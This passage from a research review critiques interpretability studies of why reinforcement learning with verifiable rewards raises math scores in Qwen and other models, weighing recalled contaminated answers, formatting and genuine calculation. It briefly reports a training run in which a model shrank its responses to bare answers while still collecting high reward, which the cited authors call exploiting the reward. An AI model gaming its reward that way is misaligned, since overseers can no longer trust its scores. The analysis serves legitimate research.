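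| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, arithmetic modulo 11 | Only the version with both strategies exceeds 95% | Fine-tuning taught the strategies, and RLVR selected and improved them |

The evidence on Llama 3.1 8B is too inconsistent to support one explanation. Some groups found gains from random rewards, while others found no gain or a decline.

Researchers could better estimate how much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain comes from recall by dividing MATH-500 into problems whose endings the model can reproduce and problems whose endings it can't. If random rewards mainly help the model recall answers, most of the gain should occur in the first group. If they elicit code reasoning or correct for a poor prompt, both groups should improve. The first group may contain more famous problems, which may also be easier, so researchers would need to match the groups by difficulty, perhaps using the scores of a model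 that can't complete the problems from partial prompts.

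## What changes inside the model when its score rises?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rises after training on worthless rewards, but scores alone can't show how much of the gain comes from remembered answers. Some researchers have therefore compared a model's internals before and after RLVR. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes the gain to a circuit that retrieves remembered answers. A study of a smaller Qwen model, trained with correct rewards, found that much of the early gain came from formatting.

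### A proposed circuit for recall

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* compares the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, with a checkpoint that Shao and colleagues had trained by rewarding wrong answers. The researchers labelled a problem *leaked* if the original model got it wrong and the trained model got it right, and *stable* if both got it right. They propose that when the trained model answers a leaked problem, layers 18 to 20 (the *Functional Anchor*) trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer, and the layers from 21 onwards (the *Structural Adapters*) then adjust the model's activations to that signal. They call the whole path the Anchor-Adapter circuit.

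Their first evidence is perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model. For a text of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *P*(token *t* | earlier text))

If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.25, the answer's perplexity is 4. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 2.

The researchers measured perplexity at the start of training and after 50, 100 and 150 steps. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B, both rose. On LiveMathBench, the recent test whose problems Qwen couldn't complete from partial prompts, both stayed high. The researchers call the divergence on MATH-500 the Perplexity Paradox and interpret it as a sign that the model goes straight from a familiar problem to a stored answer and gets worse at modelling the rest of the text.

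But a model that had become better at solving the problems would also give the correct answers more probability. The rise in perplexity for the full text isn't surprising either, because RLVR rewards the model's responses, not its predictions of problem statements. The model solves only 21% of LiveMathBench after training, so the answers there could have high perplexity simply because the model can't work them out. Measuring a checkpoint trained with correct rewards would show whether the divergence is specific to worthless rewards, but the paper doesn't include one.

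To locate the change, the researchers patched activations from the trained model into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy returned. Patching MLPs restored more accuracy than patching attention heads. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21, so the researchers place the trigger at layers 18 to 20.

But recovery was also high in much earlier layers, so this result doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. It shows that the original model's later layers can use the trained model's activations up to about layer 20 but not beyond. The same patches restored very little in Llama, but there was hardly any gain to restore because worthless rewards hadn't raised Llama's score.

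Qwen3-8B is a better comparison because its score did rise substantially, and the researchers found signs of contamination in it too. Yet its patching results resembled Llama's, which the researchers attribute to weaker leakage. Early decoding, however, showed a pattern like the one in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the evidence from this model is mixed.

For the adapters, the researchers replaced weight matrices in each MLP with constant or random ones and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The effect peaked around layers 21 and 22 for two of the three matrices, and they conclude that training changed these layers most. As the paper describes it, though, the test compares intact layers with damaged ones, so it can measure how much the output depends on a layer but not how much training changed that layer.

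### One answer, recalled or calculated

The paper's most detailed example is a MATH-500 problem that asks for *a* + *b* when the solution of −4 < 2(*x* − 1) < 8 is *a* < *x* < *b*. The answer is 4. In a successful run, early decoding shows a preliminary signal from the MLP at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 then strongly promotes 4. In a failed run, the model answers 3 even though the MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still promote 4. The researchers conclude that these later layers store the remembered answer and that the signal from layer 19 was too weak to make the model output it.

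The model's written solutions suggest a simpler explanation. In the successful run, it works out that −1 < *x* < 5 and writes −1 + 5 = 4 before it gives its final answer, so the later layers may only be copying the 4. In the failed run, it writes Python code that halves the two bounds to −2 and 4, then adds 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper one. Because of this mistake, it answers −1 + 4 = 3. The 4 that the later layers promote also appears in this working, as the uncorrected upper bound.

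Another example looks more like recall. The problem is to find an infinite sum of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers, which equals 2. When the researchers amplified certain neurons, the model listed partial sums that passed 2 at the sixth term and reached 2.519 by the twentieth, then concluded that the sums approach 2. This answer contradicts the partial sums, as we might expect if it came from memory, but the model could also have guessed a convenient whole number.

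### Resetting the trained layers

If layers 18 to 20 trigger recall, undoing the training in those layers should remove much of the gain. The researchers replaced the MLP weights there with the original model's weights and tested the modified model on the leaked problems. They did the same for layers 21 and 22.

| Version of the model | Leaked MATH-500 problems | Leaked MinervaMath problems |
|---|---|---|
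| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

On MATH-500, resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points the trained model had gained over the original. On MinervaMath, another mathematics benchmark, it removed 16 of 38. The percentages are all even, which suggests samples of 50 problems, in which case the 12-point drop on MATH-500 is six problems.

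Scores on the stable problems barely changed, so the reset didn't simply break the model. It could still have weakened the model in general, since the stable problems are ones that both versions solved and are probably easier. Resetting other groups of three layers would test whether layers 18 to 20 are special, but the reported resets cover only the two proposed groups.

The pattern reversed on LiveMathBench, which should have been the cleanest check. Accuracy on the problems that had changed from wrong to right stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers reset, while accuracy on the stable problems was more sensitive to the resets. The researchers attribute this to other differences between the two groups of problems, but such differences could also explain the MATH-500 result. The LiveMathBench result also counts against their claim that ordinary problem solving doesn't depend on these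 layers.

The researchers then ran the opposite test, keeping the trained weights only in the proposed layers and restoring the original weights everywhere else. On MinervaMath, this model scored 42% with trained layers 18 to 20, 32% with trained layers 21 and 22, and 46% with both groups, all below the original model's 50%. The researchers take the improvement to 46% as evidence that the two groups work together, but a circuit that produced the gain from training should have raised the score above 50%. The trained layers may need matching changes elsewhere in the network. If so, the resets may also lower accuracy partly by combining weights that don't fit together.

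The same reset had a much larger effect in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which went from solving 15 of 38 leaked problems (39.5%) to solving one (2.6%). The researchers limit their claim to the Qwen2.5 family. We would need to know how the reset affected this smaller model's accuracy on other problems before interpreting the drop as a loss of memory.

### Whether the leaked problems had leaked

All these tests depend on the label "leaked", which the researchers gave to a problem because the model's answer changed from wrong to right, not because the problem appeared in the training data. Answers would also change this way if training had improved the model's calculations, brought out a better method or fixed its formatting. The researchers suggest formatting and elicitation as the reasons for the small gain on LiveMathBench, but they don't explain why the same training couldn't have had these effects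 on MATH-500.

The original model's 78% score on the leaked MATH-500 problems is also puzzling, because it was supposed to have gotten these problems wrong. The researchers attribute the score to contamination from before RLVR. But by that reasoning, a problem would count as evidence of recall whether the original model solved it or failed it.

Unstable answers are a simpler explanation. If the original model solves a problem on 78% of attempts and training changes nothing, about 17% of such problems will still flip from wrong to right and get the label by chance.

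MinervaMath has a further problem. In the partial-prompt test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rarely reproduced the exact endings of its 272 problems.

| Share of the problem shown | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65.8% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 54.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 40% | 39.2% | 0% | 0% |

By this measure, MinervaMath looks like LiveMathBench, the clean comparison, rather than MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* includes its own version of the test in an appendix and reports that after RLVR, the model completed more of the leaked MinervaMath problems and answered more of them correctly. But the researchers had chosen those problems because the trained model answered them correctly, so the selection accounts for part of the rise in correct answers. The model may have seen MinervaMath in reworded form, which a test of exact endings would miss. Even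 so, there is little independent evidence that it remembers this benchmark.

### Scaling neurons and the gated test

The researchers also tried to control recall directly by choosing ten neurons in each layer and multiplying their activations by a factor α. At layer 18, reducing the activations lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and increasing them raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The researchers found no consistent effect on clean problems.

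They chose the neurons by the score

*s* = |*k*| × (1 + λ × overlap)

where *k* is the neuron's activation, λ is a constant and "overlap" is the share of the correct answer's tokens among the ten tokens that the neuron promotes most. The choice therefore uses the correct answer. Strengthening neurons that promote the correct answer should make it more likely, whether the model remembers the answer or calculates it. The lack of an effect on clean problems is some evidence against this explanation, though a change of four points would be hard to detect in a small, difficult test. In the paper's results for all 28 layers, many other layers also show swings larger than four points.

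The final experiment adds a gate, a linear probe at layer 19 that scores each prompt by how much its activation resembles those of the leaked problems. The researchers halve the activations of 50 neurons in that layer only if the score exceeds a strict threshold.

| Test | Gate opened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked MATH-500 problems | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.16% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
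| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH, easy | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The unchanged scores show only that the gate is selective. The researchers didn't alter the neurons where the gate never opened, so these rows can't show whether the neurons also help with clean problems. To find out, the researchers would have to force the gate open on those problems.

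The fall from 100% to 85.16% means that the model failed 19 problems it had previously solved. The researchers had chosen all 128 problems because the trained model solved them, so no disturbance could raise the score. The reported significance test gives *p* = 0.0000038, the chance that 19 changes would all go in the same direction if gains and losses were equally likely. Since gains were impossible, this value is not evidence about memory. Halving 50 random neurons on the same 79 problems would have been a more useful comparison. Even if the gate's labels are correct, the model still solved 60 of the 79 problems that the gate had marked as dependent on the shortcut.

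### Tracking the same features through training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder to find which of a model's internal features changed most during RLVR with correct rewards. They did not start with a hypothesis about memory. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes an activation vector as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. Each feature is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to something a person can name, such as a plus sign or the end of a paragraph.

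They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at layer 27 of 28, where each activation *x* consists of 1,536 numbers. After rescaling *x*, the autoencoder computes

*z* = TopK(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

The list *z* has 12,288 entries, one for each feature. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices to bring *x̂* as close as possible to *x*, and each column of *W*_d becomes the direction of one feature.

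Two autoencoders trained separately would number their features differently, so feature 500 in one would have nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. Du and colleagues avoided this by training one autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all the RLVR checkpoints together. They then measured how much each feature changed:

drift of feature *f* = mean of *z*_*f* after training − mean of *z*_*f* before training

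If a feature averages 0.2 before training and 0.5 afterwards, its drift is 0.3.

Over 600 training steps, most of the change occurred in about ten features. The largest drift at layer 27 was more than four times the largest at layer 6. The features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of new solution steps and the markers around formulas. Those that shrank responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting phrases. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

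However, the autoencoder fails to reproduce just over half of the variance in the activations, and the main measurements come from the last token of the prompt. RLVR could have changed the calculation in ways that appear only in the variance the autoencoder misses, or at later tokens while the model was writing, without affecting these results.

### More readable answers, then more correct ones

The reward in this study required a correct answer inside a particular marker, so Du and colleagues used three measures. *Strict* accuracy requires both the correct answer and the marker, *lenient* accuracy requires only the correct answer, and the *tag rate* is the share of responses with a valid marker.

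| Version of the model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After short RLVR | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Original, with the amplified features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The strict score more than tripled, but the model's answers were correct only slightly more often. On one problem, the original model correctly reached 7 but didn't mark it as the answer. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and marked the 7.

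The last row of the table comes from a steering experiment. The researchers left the original model's weights unchanged and added to its activations the directions of the features that had grown. This reproduced the gain in strict accuracy, while adding random directions did not. The differences in lenient accuracy are within the margin of error, so the experiment shows that these features control formatting but doesn't show that they improve the mathematics.

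With longer training, the model gave more correct answers. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the original model in that evaluation. The strict score rose from 5.0% to 40.8% and the tag rate from 10.8% to 98.3%. If the model had only learned to mark its answers, its strict score would have been about 0.300 × 0.983 = 29.5%. Formatting can therefore explain about 24.5 of the 35.8 points gained, and additional correct answers explain the other 11.3.

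Du and colleagues then looked at problems that changed from wrong to right, the pattern that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats as leakage. Under greedy decoding, the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B missed 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model solved. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. It was right on 23.5% of attempts on average, so most of these successes were probably not isolated lucky guesses. RLVR had mainly made correct solutions more frequent. The test doesn't show whether those solutions came from calculation or memory, since a model can also recall an answer on only some attempts.

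The share of RLVR's gain that prompting alone could match depended on the benchmark. On GSM8K, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the original model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, while RLVR raised it to 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500, a harder test, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RLVR raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore achieved about 97% of RLVR's gain on GSM8K but only 36% on MATH-500.

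### Features that the arithmetic needs

Du and colleagues used four criteria to find features involved in calculation. The features had to be strong in the original model's rare correct solutions, distinguish hard problems from trivial ones, grow stronger during RLVR on several benchmarks, and be prominent late in a solution. The researchers then removed these features from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model as it generated text.

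Removing the arithmetic features lowered lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Removing the arithmetic features also had very little effect on logic problems and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In one example, the model still wrote orderly steps after the ablation but used the wrong numbers. These controls are strong evidence that the trained model needs the features for arithmetic. The same ablations were inconclusive in models with three and seven billion weights.

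Adding the features to the original model and holding them at a chosen strength raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RLVR. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote, but faded in the original model. The model may need to adjust them from step to step, which holding them at a constant strength doesn't allow.

The original model may need the same features just as much, so the ablations don't show that RLVR improved the calculation. The division between formatting and calculation is also less clear than the labels suggest. The feature for arithmetic operators is labeled as formatting, but writing out more operations gives the model more intermediate results to use.

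One of Du and colleagues' training runs may have produced recall. After heavy training on an expanded version of the MATH problems, the model's responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than the marked answer, yet still earned high rewards. On problems outside the training set, the model continued to write solutions of normal length. Du and colleagues describe the short responses as a way to exploit the reward. But the reward required correct answers, so the model must have calculated them without writing out the steps, remembered them or used some cue in the problems.

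### How far a few words can go

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the accuracy gained from training depends on particular words in the solution. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, the original model was right on 10.0% of attempts and the trained model on 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the original's. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

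The trained model usually began its responses with the word "Alright". Making the original model start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so the original model must already have had the abilities needed for this part of the improvement.

The other replacements are harder to interpret. When the researchers kept the same opening but used the original model's top choice at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's choices at those points mattered. Some of those tokens may have changed the layout or the method. Others may have been numbers that the trained model had calculated correctly, in which case inserting them also gave the original model the results of those calculations.

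### Stronger connections in the trained model

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared connections instead of features. They studied four pairs of models with about seven billion weights, one from before and one from after further training. For a connection that carries the output *O* of one attention or MLP layer into the input *H* of a later layer, they estimated

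importance ≈ −(gradient of the loss with respect to *H*) · *O*

The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes with each entry of *H*, so the formula estimates how much the loss would rise if the connection were removed. This method, called edge attribution patching, scores every connection at once instead of ablating each one separately.

Three of the pairs used GRPO or PPO, a related reinforcement learning method. In these pairs, the average size of the scores mostly rose, and a few very strong connections dominated less. In a Mistral model on MATH problems, for example, the average rose by 13% when the researchers used the longest excerpts. The fourth pair used DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its average did not rise consistently. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning brings more of the network into use and makes its processing more flexible.

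These measurements can't explain the higher scores, because the study included only problems that both models in a pair had solved. It also measured each model on its own written solution, so a change in wording could alter the importance of a connection. The DPO pair started from a different model and used different training data, so its different behavior may not be due to the training method. Recall, formatting and better calculation could all strengthen many connections.

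Nagar and Tan used more informative controls in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), though they tested tic-tac-toe instead of mathematics. They made untrained models answer in exactly the format that GRPO rewards. These models chose the best move 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% after training, so format can't explain most of the gain.

In their best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, probes read facts about the board equally well before and after training. When the researchers replaced a late-layer activation with one from a board that called for a different move, the model switched to that board's best move in 66 of 100 cases. An activation from an unrelated board changed the move in only 12, so the swap didn't work merely by disturbing the model.

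### Telling recall, formatting and calculation apart

Higher answer probability, stronger features and a drop after ablation fit more than one explanation for a rise in score. Some other tests would give different results for each explanation. The table assumes that only one explanation applies.

| Test | Recalled answers | Formatting | Better calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept correct answers in any format | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain remains |
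| Change the numbers in the problems | Gain disappears | Gain remains under strict grading | Gain remains |
| Compare problems the model has seen with equally hard new ones | Gain only on seen problems | Similar gain on both | Similar gain on both |
| Remove arithmetic features from both versions of the model | Gain largely remains | Gain remains in the share of marked answers | Gain shrinks |

Du and colleagues ran the first test, which clearly separates formatting from additional correct answers in their small Qwen model. They ran only half of the last test, because they removed the features from the trained models but not from the original. If removing them from the original model lowered its accuracy by as large a share, we could conclude that RLVR probably made the model use an existing calculation more reliably.

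*Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports none of the first three comparisons for its leaked problems. Its resets show that changes in layers 18 to 20 contribute to some of the trained model's successes on MATH-500. MATH-500 shows strong signs of contamination, so recall may be involved, but the resets do not reveal whether these layers retrieve answers or help to work them out.

Researchers could test whether layers 18 to 20 retrieve memorized answers by writing new problems and adding a random half of them, with their solutions, to a model's training text. They would then train some copies of that model with worthless rewards and others with correct ones. The random split should make the two halves equally hard. If the layers retrieve answers, resetting them should lower the score on the half the model had seen and barely change the score on the other half. Resetting three other layers should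 not have the same effect. If resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered both scores equally, those layers would be part of how the model solves problems in general.
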